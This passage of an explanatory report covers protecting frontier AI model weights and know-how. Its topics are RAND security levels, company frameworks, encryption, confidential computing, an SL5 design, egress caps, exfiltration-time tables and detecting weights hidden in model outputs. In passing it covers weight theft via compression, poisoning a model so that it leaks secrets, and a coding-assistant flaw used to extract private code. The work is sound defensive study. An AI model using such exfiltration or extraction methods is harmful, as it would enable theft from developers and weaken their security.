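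Google DeepMind started from a lower level. Its security recommendations depend on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, criticised the February 2025 version of the recommendations for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover attacks by insiders or crime syndicates.

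Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a heightened standard called "Security Level 2+" but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. RAND has no level called 2+, so readers can't tell from the label alone which of RAND's attackers the standard should stop. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies security measures before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains.

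OpenAI has been the least specific about attackers. In its first *Preparedness Framework*, in 2023, it promised security "appropriately tailored" to prevent exfiltration of models with a high or critical level of risk. The 2025 version requires safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical threshold, even while it is still in development. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that High capabilities trigger security controls but that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical ones. Nevo's essay criticized OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

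OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's law and the EU Code, lists security measures including encryption, approval by more than one person, staff screening and outside testing. It doesn't name a security level or the attackers that the measures should stop. For the EU, the document is only a public summary of a longer framework, so the AI Office may have a Security Goal that the public can't see.

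OpenAI did act when a model approached its highest threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The company was strengthening encryption and weight protection, and had paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It confirmed the Critical designation in September. The episode suggests that a capability trigger can change a company's behaviour even when the written policy is thin, but it doesn't show outsiders whether a crime syndicate could now steal Astra.

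### Where the companies actually stand

Nobody has published a full independent assessment of these companies against RAND's levels. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues listed urgent steps that frontier companies had not yet fully taken. They relied mainly on the interviews, including those with company staff. The steps included keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running insider-threat programmes. RAND places the first at SL2 and the others at SL3.

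A year later, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some still much lower. She based the estimate on her own judgment because no such information was public. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, which gives her unusually good access but also an interest in persuading people that security is inadequate.

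In their 2026 report on protecting algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices needed at the lower levels. This is a cautious guess about insights rather than weights, but it fits Thiergart's account.

All three estimates put the typical company around SL2 or SL3. They predate the tighter controls OpenAI introduced in August 2026. They also assign each company a single level, although a company can have excellent network security and still fail to notice an employee copying files. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google, which most people regard as a leader in security, with more than 500 documents on chip design.

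### The dispute over SL5

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable states was "currently not feasible". They thought developing and deploying the missing defences could take around five years, and might not happen unless someone pushed for it.

In a later essay, Nevo proposes a government-led effort over two to three years to make SL5 available as an option. It would start with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. Full-scale, government-owned facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. He writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined attack by a top state.

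He doesn't expect companies to pay for this themselves, because they would suffer only part of the harm. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in Heron to use in a future war, Larkfield's profits would be unaffected until the war came. A company that was alone in spending heavily on security would also lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic gave much the same reason for making some of its commitments depend on what other companies do.

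The objections are serious, and Thiergart, who wants SL5, makes several herself. She thinks that government security clearances take too long for the industry, that much of its technical staff is not American, and that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much to be workable. She also lists as an open question whether companies could keep serving models at all under SL5. The design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has limited connectivity and fixed software, which would be awkward for Larkfield's sixty business customers.

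OpenAI's recent experience gives some idea of the expense and delay that much smaller changes can cause. After the Hugging Face incident, the company tightened security in its existing research environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened security and monitoring. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models. These measures were mostly meant to contain OpenAI's own models, but isolating a network also makes it harder to attack from outside.

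A sceptic could add that stolen weights lose their value quickly. If the best downloadable model is only about three months behind the best closed one on sale, a state that spends years and a billion dollars on a theft may gain very little time. Thiergart responds that states would also have reason to sabotage each other's models. If AI systems start doing most AI research, an attacker who secretly corrupted a rival's training could put that rival permanently behind, even if both sides had equally good models beforehand. The three-month figure also leaves out unreleased models, which a state would most want.

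The case for creating the option of an SL5 facility now seems stronger than the case for requiring SL5 of companies today. A government that discovers in 2028 that it needs such a facility can't build one in a few months, though preparing now will waste a great deal of money if the need never comes. Nevo argues that creating the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress, but the work would compete for scarce chip designers and security engineers.

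Larkfield would need ten years to earn $20 billion in revenue, so it cannot build an SL5 facility alone. It can aim for SL3 throughout the company, add the SL4 measures that take longest to install, and decide in advance what it would do with a model too dangerous to keep at that level. It might hand the model to a government facility, if one exists by then, or not train it.

### Writing a goal that could fail

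Suppose Larkfield's first draft of its Security Goal reads: "We protect our models from sophisticated threat actors using industry-leading safeguards." No event could show that Larkfield had missed this goal. If someone stole Heron, the company could say that the thief was unusually sophisticated.

A better draft would say that from 1 March 2027 Larkfield will protect every copy of Heron's weights against ten professional criminals with $1 million and six months, and against any single employee, including system administrators and senior researchers. It would also say that Larkfield does not expect to stop a state that targets Heron specifically, and explain why it accepts that risk. Each year an outside team would try to steal the weights, once from the internet and once with an ordinary researcher's login. If the team succeeded, Larkfield would stop training more capable models until it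 had fixed the weakness.

The AI Office could check that draft against evidence. It could ask why the goal starts in March if Heron is already on sale, or whether "every copy" includes copies researchers use for experiments. It could also challenge the exclusion of state attackers, particularly if Larkfield's own tests show that Heron is good at finding software flaws.

Companies that state specific security goals are easier to criticize than those that state vague ones. Outsiders could see Anthropic narrow its standard in 2025 because the company had said which insiders the standard excluded. OpenAI's public list of controls gives them no comparable way to notice if it changes which attackers it plans for. Regulators who compare the two companies should be careful not to penalize Anthropic for disclosing more.

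Foreign agencies could probably guess that a company with 900 employees can't stop them, so publishing Larkfield's exclusions would probably reveal little about where it is weak. The dates, test results and known gaps are more sensitive, and Larkfield can give those to the AI Office in confidence while publishing the list of attackers.

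## Protecting the model weights

Larkfield's Security Goal covers every copy of Heron's weights, from the first one saved during training to the last one deleted. The fourth appendix of the EU Code of Practice, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists controls for meeting such a goal. Each entry pairs an objective, such as preventing unauthorised copying, with a measure that should achieve it. A recital allows other methods if a developer can demonstrate that they are more efficient and at least as secure.

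Appendix 4.1 covers the company's whole network and calls for multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, email filtering, rules about USB drives and regular software updates. These measures stop ordinary break-ins that begin with a stolen password, a phishing email or a software flaw that the maker has already fixed. To show that they are in place, Larkfield can produce an automatic report of every laptop that lacks the latest updates and every account that needs only a password.

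Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 cover the weights themselves, which a data centre's existing security certificates may not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists gaps in current standards, including the lack of a definition of weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. A data centre could therefore pass its audit even if no one had counted the copies of Heron it holds.

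### Finding every copy

Larkfield's training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run. If it saves one every four hours for 90 days, Larkfield will have 540 checkpoints of 2 terabytes each. The last few dozen are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Engineers then make more copies to test Heron, fine-tune it and serve it to customers.

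The Code requires a secure internal register of every device and location that stores weights. An attacker who can't get into the main storage will look for a forgotten copy on a less secure machine, and Larkfield can't guard a copy it doesn't know about. To check the register, an auditor can scan the company's storage for very large files and look for checkpoints that aren't listed.

The Code also calls for access controls on every device that stores weights, with an alert if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. The requirement is aimed at employees who put a checkpoint on a personal machine, whether to sell it or to work from home. A tester can copy a dummy file the size of the weights to an unregistered laptop and time the alert. Copying Heron takes about 4½ hours, so an alert the next morning is too late.

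### Encryption and its keys

Weights in storage or in transit need encryption with at least 256-bit security, although the words "as appropriate" give developers some discretion. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to guess, so someone who steals a backup drive or taps the cable between two data centres gets only unreadable data.

A thief who can't read the encrypted weights will try to steal the key. The Code therefore requires developers to keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores them where ordinary software can't read them. RAND describes an attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service in which the attackers used a stolen key to forge login credentials and enter the accounts of dozens of organisations. Encryption also doesn't stop an intruder who logs in as someone with permission to decrypt the weights.

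An inspector can test the encryption by pulling a drive out of a rack, connecting it to another computer and checking that nothing on it is readable. The key system's logs should also show which machines requested the key and when.

A server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. The Code allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Otherwise a readable copy could stay on a disk after the job ends, perhaps in a temporary file or an automatic crash record. An inspector can search the disks for such copies. Memory isn't completely safe from someone in the room either. RAND notes that attackers have recovered data from memory chips by freezing them.

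### Confidential computing

While Heron answers a question, its decrypted weights are in the server's memory. On an ordinary server, a hacker or administrator who controls the operating system can read them. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in hardware that keeps data encrypted outside the chip and can prove which code it is running.

The proof is called attestation. When the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Larkfield's key server checks the signature to confirm that the chip is genuine, then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both checks succeed, the server releases the decryption key for Heron's weights, and the chip decrypts them in memory that the operating system can't read. An inspector can change one line of the approved software and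 confirm that the server does not release the decryption key.

Large models run mostly on specialised AI chips, which sit alongside the server's main processor. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to protect them. The AI chip can have its own built-in protection, or the developer can extend the main processor's protected area to include it. The paper also treats protecting customers' data and protecting the model as separate parts of the problem. Larkfield should check which of these a cloud company offers, because a service that keeps a hospital's records private doesn't necessarily hide Heron's weights from the service's own administrators.

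Confidential computing can't stop approved software from leaking the weights through its own flaws, and a well-equipped attacker may be able to open up the chip. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production use. RAND lists it as an SL4 measure, to use "when available", and the Code again says "as appropriate". Larkfield could reasonably postpone it on servers in its own buildings, but would have a much weaker case on rented machines, where another company's staff control the operating system.

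### People, software and buildings

Most of Larkfield's researchers need to use Heron but not copy it. They can work through a hardened interface, a program that lets them run the model and measure its behaviour without giving them the weight files. The Code requires developers to limit how many people can access the weights without such an interface.

It doesn't specify how many people should have access, and RAND's experts disagreed about the number. Some insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access. Others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary, infeasible or not worthwhile. RAND argues that better interfaces make it easier to limit access. For example, Larkfield could let 300 researchers experiment on Heron through an interface while only 40 administrators can open the weight files.

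Every person and program with access needs explicit authorisation, enforced through multi-factor authentication, and the developer must recheck the access list at least every six months. Between checks, a former administrator could keep a working login for up to six months. Larkfield would do better to connect the list to its personnel records, so that access ends on the day someone changes jobs, and use the six-monthly check to catch mistakes.

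Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one account, or bribes one employee, still needs a second person's approval. The request log is good evidence that the system exists, but an auditor should also check how long the approvals took, because someone who approves every request within five seconds isn't reading them.

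Software with access to the weights can leak them too. A debugging tool might return raw weights to anyone who sends it an unusual command. The Code requires a thorough review of every interface to the weights by a security team, an automated review at least as strict as the company's best, or both. Larkfield should keep the fingerprint of the version it reviewed so that an inspector can confirm that the same version is running.

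These controls are much less useful if an intruder can reach the machines. The Code limits entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to the people who need to be there, and requires regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices. RAND cites a data centre in Chicago where intruders overpowered a guard and stole server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. An inspector can compare the door records with the staff list, or plant a harmless device and time how long staff take to find it. In a rented building, Larkfield needs a contract that allows such tests.

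### Deletion

RAND warns that a company gives attackers a low-risk opportunity to steal model weights when it discards electronic storage without wiping or destroying it.

If Larkfield encrypted each checkpoint with a separate key, it can make every copy of a checkpoint unreadable by destroying that checkpoint's key. This works only if nobody kept a copy of the key or a decrypted version of the checkpoint. Larkfield should therefore also wipe or shred the drives and record each serial number in the register. An auditor can then pick twenty retired drives from the purchase records and ask for proof of what happened to each one.

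Deleting most checkpoints soon after training also makes sense. If Larkfield keeps ten of its 540 checkpoints, it has 530 fewer files to guard, and an attacker has far fewer places to look.

### The SL5 Task Force's design

The Code's controls suit a company whose systems are connected to the internet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for reaching SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The SL5 Task Force published it as a preliminary draft in March 2026. The acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though being listed doesn't imply that they endorse the whole draft.

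The draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and getting new features into chips. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The main use case is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes strict isolation easier to accept.

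The design has two layers. Staff develop, train and use models on the outer layer, a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites through encrypted connections. Each connection passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Weight enclaves inside that network hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. These include the systems used to train, fine-tune and run the model and to study its internal workings. An enclave must fit inside a single building and can't have a direct network connection to another enclave. An intruder who takes over a researcher's computer in the outer network still has to get through the enclave's boundary.

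Only signed code would run in an enclave. Larkfield would have to test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the AI chips would not run anything unsigned. This would stop an intruder from running their own tools next to the weights. It would also stop a researcher from typing in a quick experiment, since the standard bans interactive coding in enclaves. To limit the loss of productivity, Thiergart and colleagues would let AI models run experimental code on confined machines in the outer network, away from the weights.

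The last barrier is a limit on how much data can leave the enclave per second. Hardware enforces it, so an intruder with full control of the enclave's software can't raise it. The limit also works when nobody has noticed the intruder. If Larkfield needs to move more data than the limit allows, staff must carry it out on encrypted physical media. Those could be stolen, so Larkfield would want the decryption key to travel separately. The standard requires the company to test whether data can get out, but lets it decide how often.

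### Where the design is incomplete

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the features that isolate memory and verify code depend on the protected area of the server's main processor. The standard calls for the AI chip to control these features itself, so that it stays secure even if an attacker takes over the rest of the server. They also note that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, although a state might well gain physical access to the servers.

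Even if a chip runs only signed code, an attacker might leak secret data by running approved, individually harmless operations in a particular order. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible solution is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that checks the order of operations and does not trust the main processor. Developers could also combine operations into larger blocks and verify each block in advance. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it would make their software more complicated.

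New security features take years to reach a finished chip, so Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed. They say it is an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. The Foundation for American Innovation points to a related problem, which is that the fast networks connecting AI chips to each other lack places where a security team could inspect or block traffic.

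Training one model across several sites is harder still. The sites must keep exchanging updates to the weights, and the standard forbids direct network links between their enclaves. If each update to Heron contains a two-byte number for every weight, it is 1.6 × 10^13 bits long and would take 185 days to send at one megabit per second. A courier with a drive could deliver it in 12 hours, but developers today exchange updates far more often than that.

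Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. They also don't know whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and have asked for evidence either way.

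The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its buildings, but questions how much assurance that provides. It also does not specify the size of the cap on outgoing data, which is the most important number in the design.

### Working out the cap

Larkfield serves customers from a version of Heron that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because it runs faster. With one trillion weights, the file is 8 × 10^12 bits. The time a theft would take is that number divided by the rate at which data can leave.

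At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, an attacker could copy the weights out in about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, the transfer would take 93 days, giving Larkfield's security team much more time to notice it.

But customers' answers have to leave through the same boundary. Suppose Heron produces a million tokens per second across all its customers, at four bytes per token, or 32 megabits per second. A cap high enough for that traffic would also let a thief copy out the weights in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity would need about a month, but would be harder to spot.

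The standard states its underlying assumption, that the weights must be much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. This holds for training in a single building, where the outputs are mostly progress reports. It can also hold for internal research. One megabit per second is enough for about 31,000 tokens per second, or roughly 100 for each of Larkfield's 300 researchers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output by removing a model's reasoning text before its answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model carry it out. The assumption fails for a popular commercial service, and it fails sooner if the service produces images or video.

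### What compression changes

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, because they can repair the model with further training afterwards. Those factors are relative to 16 bits per weight. Larkfield's file already uses 8, so it would shrink by a factor of 8 to 50. The 93-day transfer would then take 12 days at the lower factor and less than two at the higher one. The three-day transfer at 32 megabits per second would take nine hours or less.

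The 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights. For much larger models, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and the results suggested that larger models are easier to compress. This does not establish that a model like Heron could be compressed 100-fold without damage. But a developer setting a cap should start from one bit per weight or less, rather than from the size of the stored file. To keep the full 93 days at one bit per weight, Larkfield would need a cap of 125 kilobits per second, enough for about 3,900 tokens per second.

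Compression can also help the defender. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that text is generally much easier to compress than weights, so a company can compress its customers' answers and lower the cap. An uncompressed token needs at most about 17 bits. If a small language model predicts the next token, the system can give likely tokens very short codes, which shrinks real chat text to about a tenth of that size. A million tokens per second would then fit into about 1.7 megabits per second. The computer that unpacks the text outside the enclave must run exactly the same small model, and tiny numerical differences between the two machines can garble the result.

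Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested a much more extreme method. A small model outside the enclave drafts an answer and sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the enclave. In tests with Anthropic's models, this closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the small and large models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. On the easier problems, the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from checking its own work. The tests covered only mathematics, science and code. Heron's paying customers would probably not accept this as a substitute, but it might suit a model too dangerous to serve any other way.

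The table shows how long the weights would take to leave at each rate, if the thief had the whole connection.

| Cap on outgoing data | What it allows | At 8 bits per weight | At 1 bit per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | Ordinary data-centre traffic | 13 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 32 megabits per second | A million tokens per second, four bytes each | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 1.7 megabits per second | A million tokens per second, compressed | 54 days | 7 days |
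| 1 megabit per second | 31,000 tokens per second, four bytes each | 93 days | 12 days |
| 20 kilobits per second | 2,000 answers per second, ten bits each | 13 years | 19 months |

These figures help to explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about limits on output. Some called the limits incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both groups could be right if the first was thinking of a research cluster and the second of a service with millions of users.

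### Checking what leaves

For a busy service, Larkfield can also check the model's answers for stolen weights. An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in replies to fake customers by altering the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to detect this. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number that the developer can record. A separate, trusted server repeats the calculation with the same number and compares the results. Many of the word changes needed to hide data show up as mismatches.

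Some mismatches occur without any theft because two machines can round the same calculation differently, and an attacker can hide a little data among these mismatches. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5 percent. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

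Heron's customers receive about 346 gigabytes a day at 32 megabits per second. If the same 0.5 percent applied, a thief could take 1.7 gigabytes a day and would need about 580 days to take the 8-bit file, or 72 days at one bit per weight. The check covers only data hidden in answers, so a thief would look for another way to get the weights out. A hardware cap limits every network route, but it applies equally to answers and stolen weights. Larkfield therefore needs both the check and the cap on servers that handle customers, and can rely more on a low cap for training and research.

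### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Anthropic has used a version of this control since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights. They were among more than 100 security controls, most of which followed established practice at other companies. Anthropic called the bandwidth controls more unusual and experimental.

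The controls rely on the size of the weights. Stealing them requires a large transfer, which shows up as unusual traffic that security systems can then block. Anthropic expects to lower the limits on transfers over time until an attacker who has already broken in would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone notices. This approach depends more on detection than the SL5 design, whose cap is supposed to hold even if nobody notices the attack. Anthropic also wrote that it may eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and that the limits are a step towards that.

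To set the limits, the company's staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. The company reported that what they learned made them better at detecting and responding to attacks, a benefit that didn't depend on catching a thief. Larkfield could expect the same, and might start by measuring its traffic for a month before it restricts anything.

Anthropic didn't publish the limits or say whether hardware enforces them. It listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as a remaining task, so some traffic may still have been exempt in 2025. Outsiders can't tell from what it disclosed whether stealing Claude Opus 4's weights would have taken an hour or a month.

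A developer could give the public a more useful figure without revealing its exact rate cap or the size of its model. Larkfield could state that, at one bit per weight, copying Heron through its research network would take at least ten days. The AI Office could then check this figure by requesting the rate cap, the number of weights, the list of exemptions and the traffic logs.

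## Protecting fine-tuning data, code and design knowledge

Someone who can't get Heron's weights might still want to learn how Larkfield produced them or to interfere with the next model. Larkfield therefore aims to keep its pipeline secret and to prevent tampering with it. The pipeline includes the fine-tuning conversations, the training code, the filtering rule, and the people and suppliers who work on them.

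These aims need different defences. A collection of public web pages contains no secrets, but an attacker can plant harmful text in it. If a researcher explains the filtering rule to a friend, Larkfield loses the secret even though nothing in the pipeline has changed.

The security appendix of the EU Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, has no control specifically for algorithmic insights, though its general network controls would give design documents some protection. RAND's 2026 report on keeping such insights secret is much more detailed.

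### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker might obtain an insight, including 38 from RAND's work on model weights. The six they added are surveillance from outside the building, hidden recorders inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing out information in conversation, learning from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

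Larkfield's filtering rule is short enough to pass on in conversation, so a cap on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect it. Larkfield can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but not the rule, because parts of it will turn up in notebooks, chat messages, slides for executives and drafts of conference papers.

Some insights become visible when a product launches. Competitors who saw a model reason at length before answering could try to build one that did the same, even without leaked code. Larkfield's filtering rule leaves no obvious trace in Heron's answers, so Larkfield has a better chance of keeping it secret.

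The experts RAND consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised outside software. These routes depend mostly on the defender's mistakes. The experts were most worried about human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people. For example, a stranger at a conference might tell a Larkfield researcher that filtering web text no longer matters, prompting the researcher to explain why it does. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

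A newer problem is that an internal coding assistant with access to Larkfield's whole codebase might suggest lines from a repository that the employee using it isn't allowed to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and passwords from private repositories. Larkfield can test its assistant by putting an invented function in a restricted repository and trying to get the assistant to reveal it to an account without access to that repository.

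The ratings come from only 20 experts, who took part in a May 2025 workshop in person or by worksheet. Three specialised in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research. That mix may have made spying seem more prominent, and it left few people to represent the researchers who would have to work under the restrictions.

### Five levels of protection for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the corresponding RAND level.

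| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal testing; intrusion detection | Very small |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments; sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices or USB drives; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
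| ISL4 | Leading state agencies, standard operation | Encryption between compartments; two-person access; no wireless internet in secure areas; strict travel rules | Changes how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | No shared staff between top compartments; no remote work; living quarters on site | Security rules hold even when systems are down |

A company can protect different assets at different levels. For example, it might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a company should keep secret. Publishing a training method helps other scientists, and people disagree about whether wider access to general improvements in AI does more good than harm.

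ISL4 includes some techniques from espionage, such as the canary trap, in which a company gives different people slightly different false details and sees which version leaks. Larkfield could give each of four teams a different fake threshold for its filter. If a rival's engineer later mentioned one of them, Larkfield would know which team to investigate. But the teams would have to work around the false numbers, and researchers who learned of the trick might stop trusting internal documents.

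### Compartments and their cost

The RAND report mainly recommends compartmentalisation, dividing secrets into groups and giving each employee access only to the groups they need. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. ISL3 requires named compartments with lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4, encryption and the operating system enforce the boundaries, so even an administrator in one compartment can't read files in another.

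Larkfield promises in its Security Goal to protect the weights against any single employee, but it can't promise the same for ideas the employee already knows. Compartments instead limit how many people know each idea and how many ideas one person can take.

Suppose each person who knows the filtering rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If all 300 researchers know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 percent. If only the 12 people on the data team know it, the chance is about 1.2 percent. The reduction would be smaller if a spy identified those 12 people and targeted them.

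The restriction can also hide the cause of a problem. Suppose Larkfield's programming team finds that its newest model has become worse at an old programming language. The filtering rule has been discarding forum posts about that language, but nobody on the team knows about the rule. They could spend weeks changing their own training method. Larkfield could appoint someone who sees both compartments to catch such problems, but that person would be an especially valuable target for bribery, and ISL5 doesn't allow anyone to work in two of the top compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

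Secrecy can also make tampering harder to detect. If only 12 people can read the filter's code, only 12 people can notice that one of them has changed it to let harmful documents through.

The experts disagreed sharply about measures that would disrupt research. Most on both sides accepted that strong security was expensive and that there was a threat, but they differed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense. For Larkfield, ISL3 seems justified for a few insights and ISL2 for the rest. Larkfield should also set an end date for each compartment. A rule worth five months of the field's progress may not need guarding after two years, because others will probably have found something as good by then.

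### The Google conviction

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents rather than model weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. During this time he was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

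A San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), finding insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

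Two thousand pages of text take up a few megabytes, so an alarm set for transfers the size of model weights would not have gone off. Exit screening would have come too late, because the files had been in Ding's personal account for at least seven months when he resigned. Two ISL3 measures would have been more likely to work. Data-loss software can block uploads of labelled documents to personal accounts, and behaviour monitoring can flag an engineer who copies files month after month.

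### The OpenAI accusation

In an October 2026 case, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials describe an effort to capture sensitive discussions of the company's technology. The engineer is presumed innocent, and Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

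Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the allegations. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted, and the company concluded that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it two days earlier. Prosecutors say that the engineer had no authority to enter the room, that cameras showed him near it on several dates, and that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. They also say that security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet and a similar device.

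Encrypting Larkfield's weights would not stop a recorder like this one, whoever installed it. Larkfield can search its meeting rooms regularly and forbid outside electronics where staff discuss its most sensitive work. These measures should also cover the rooms executives use, since executives hear about secrets from many compartments.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of Heron's skills without breaking into anything by using distillation, which means sending Heron many questions and training another model on the answers. Distillation doesn't require access to Heron's weights, so it works even if they are encrypted and kept in a guarded building.

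In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders can't easily check these attributions because much of the evidence is in Anthropic's account and traffic records.

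The average account would have sent fewer than 700 questions, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed in a few months, so a limit on each account would miss many of these accounts. The volume of data is also small. At 1,000 tokens per answer and four bytes per token, 16 million answers would come to 64 gigabytes. Heron sends its customers that much text in less than five hours, so a bandwidth cap low enough to prevent the copying would also prevent Heron from serving its customers.

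Distillation has limits as a method of theft. The copier needs a reasonably good model to start with and the computing power to train it. The copy learns only from answers to the questions the copier asked. It may not learn to refuse dangerous requests, because the copier chooses which answers to keep.

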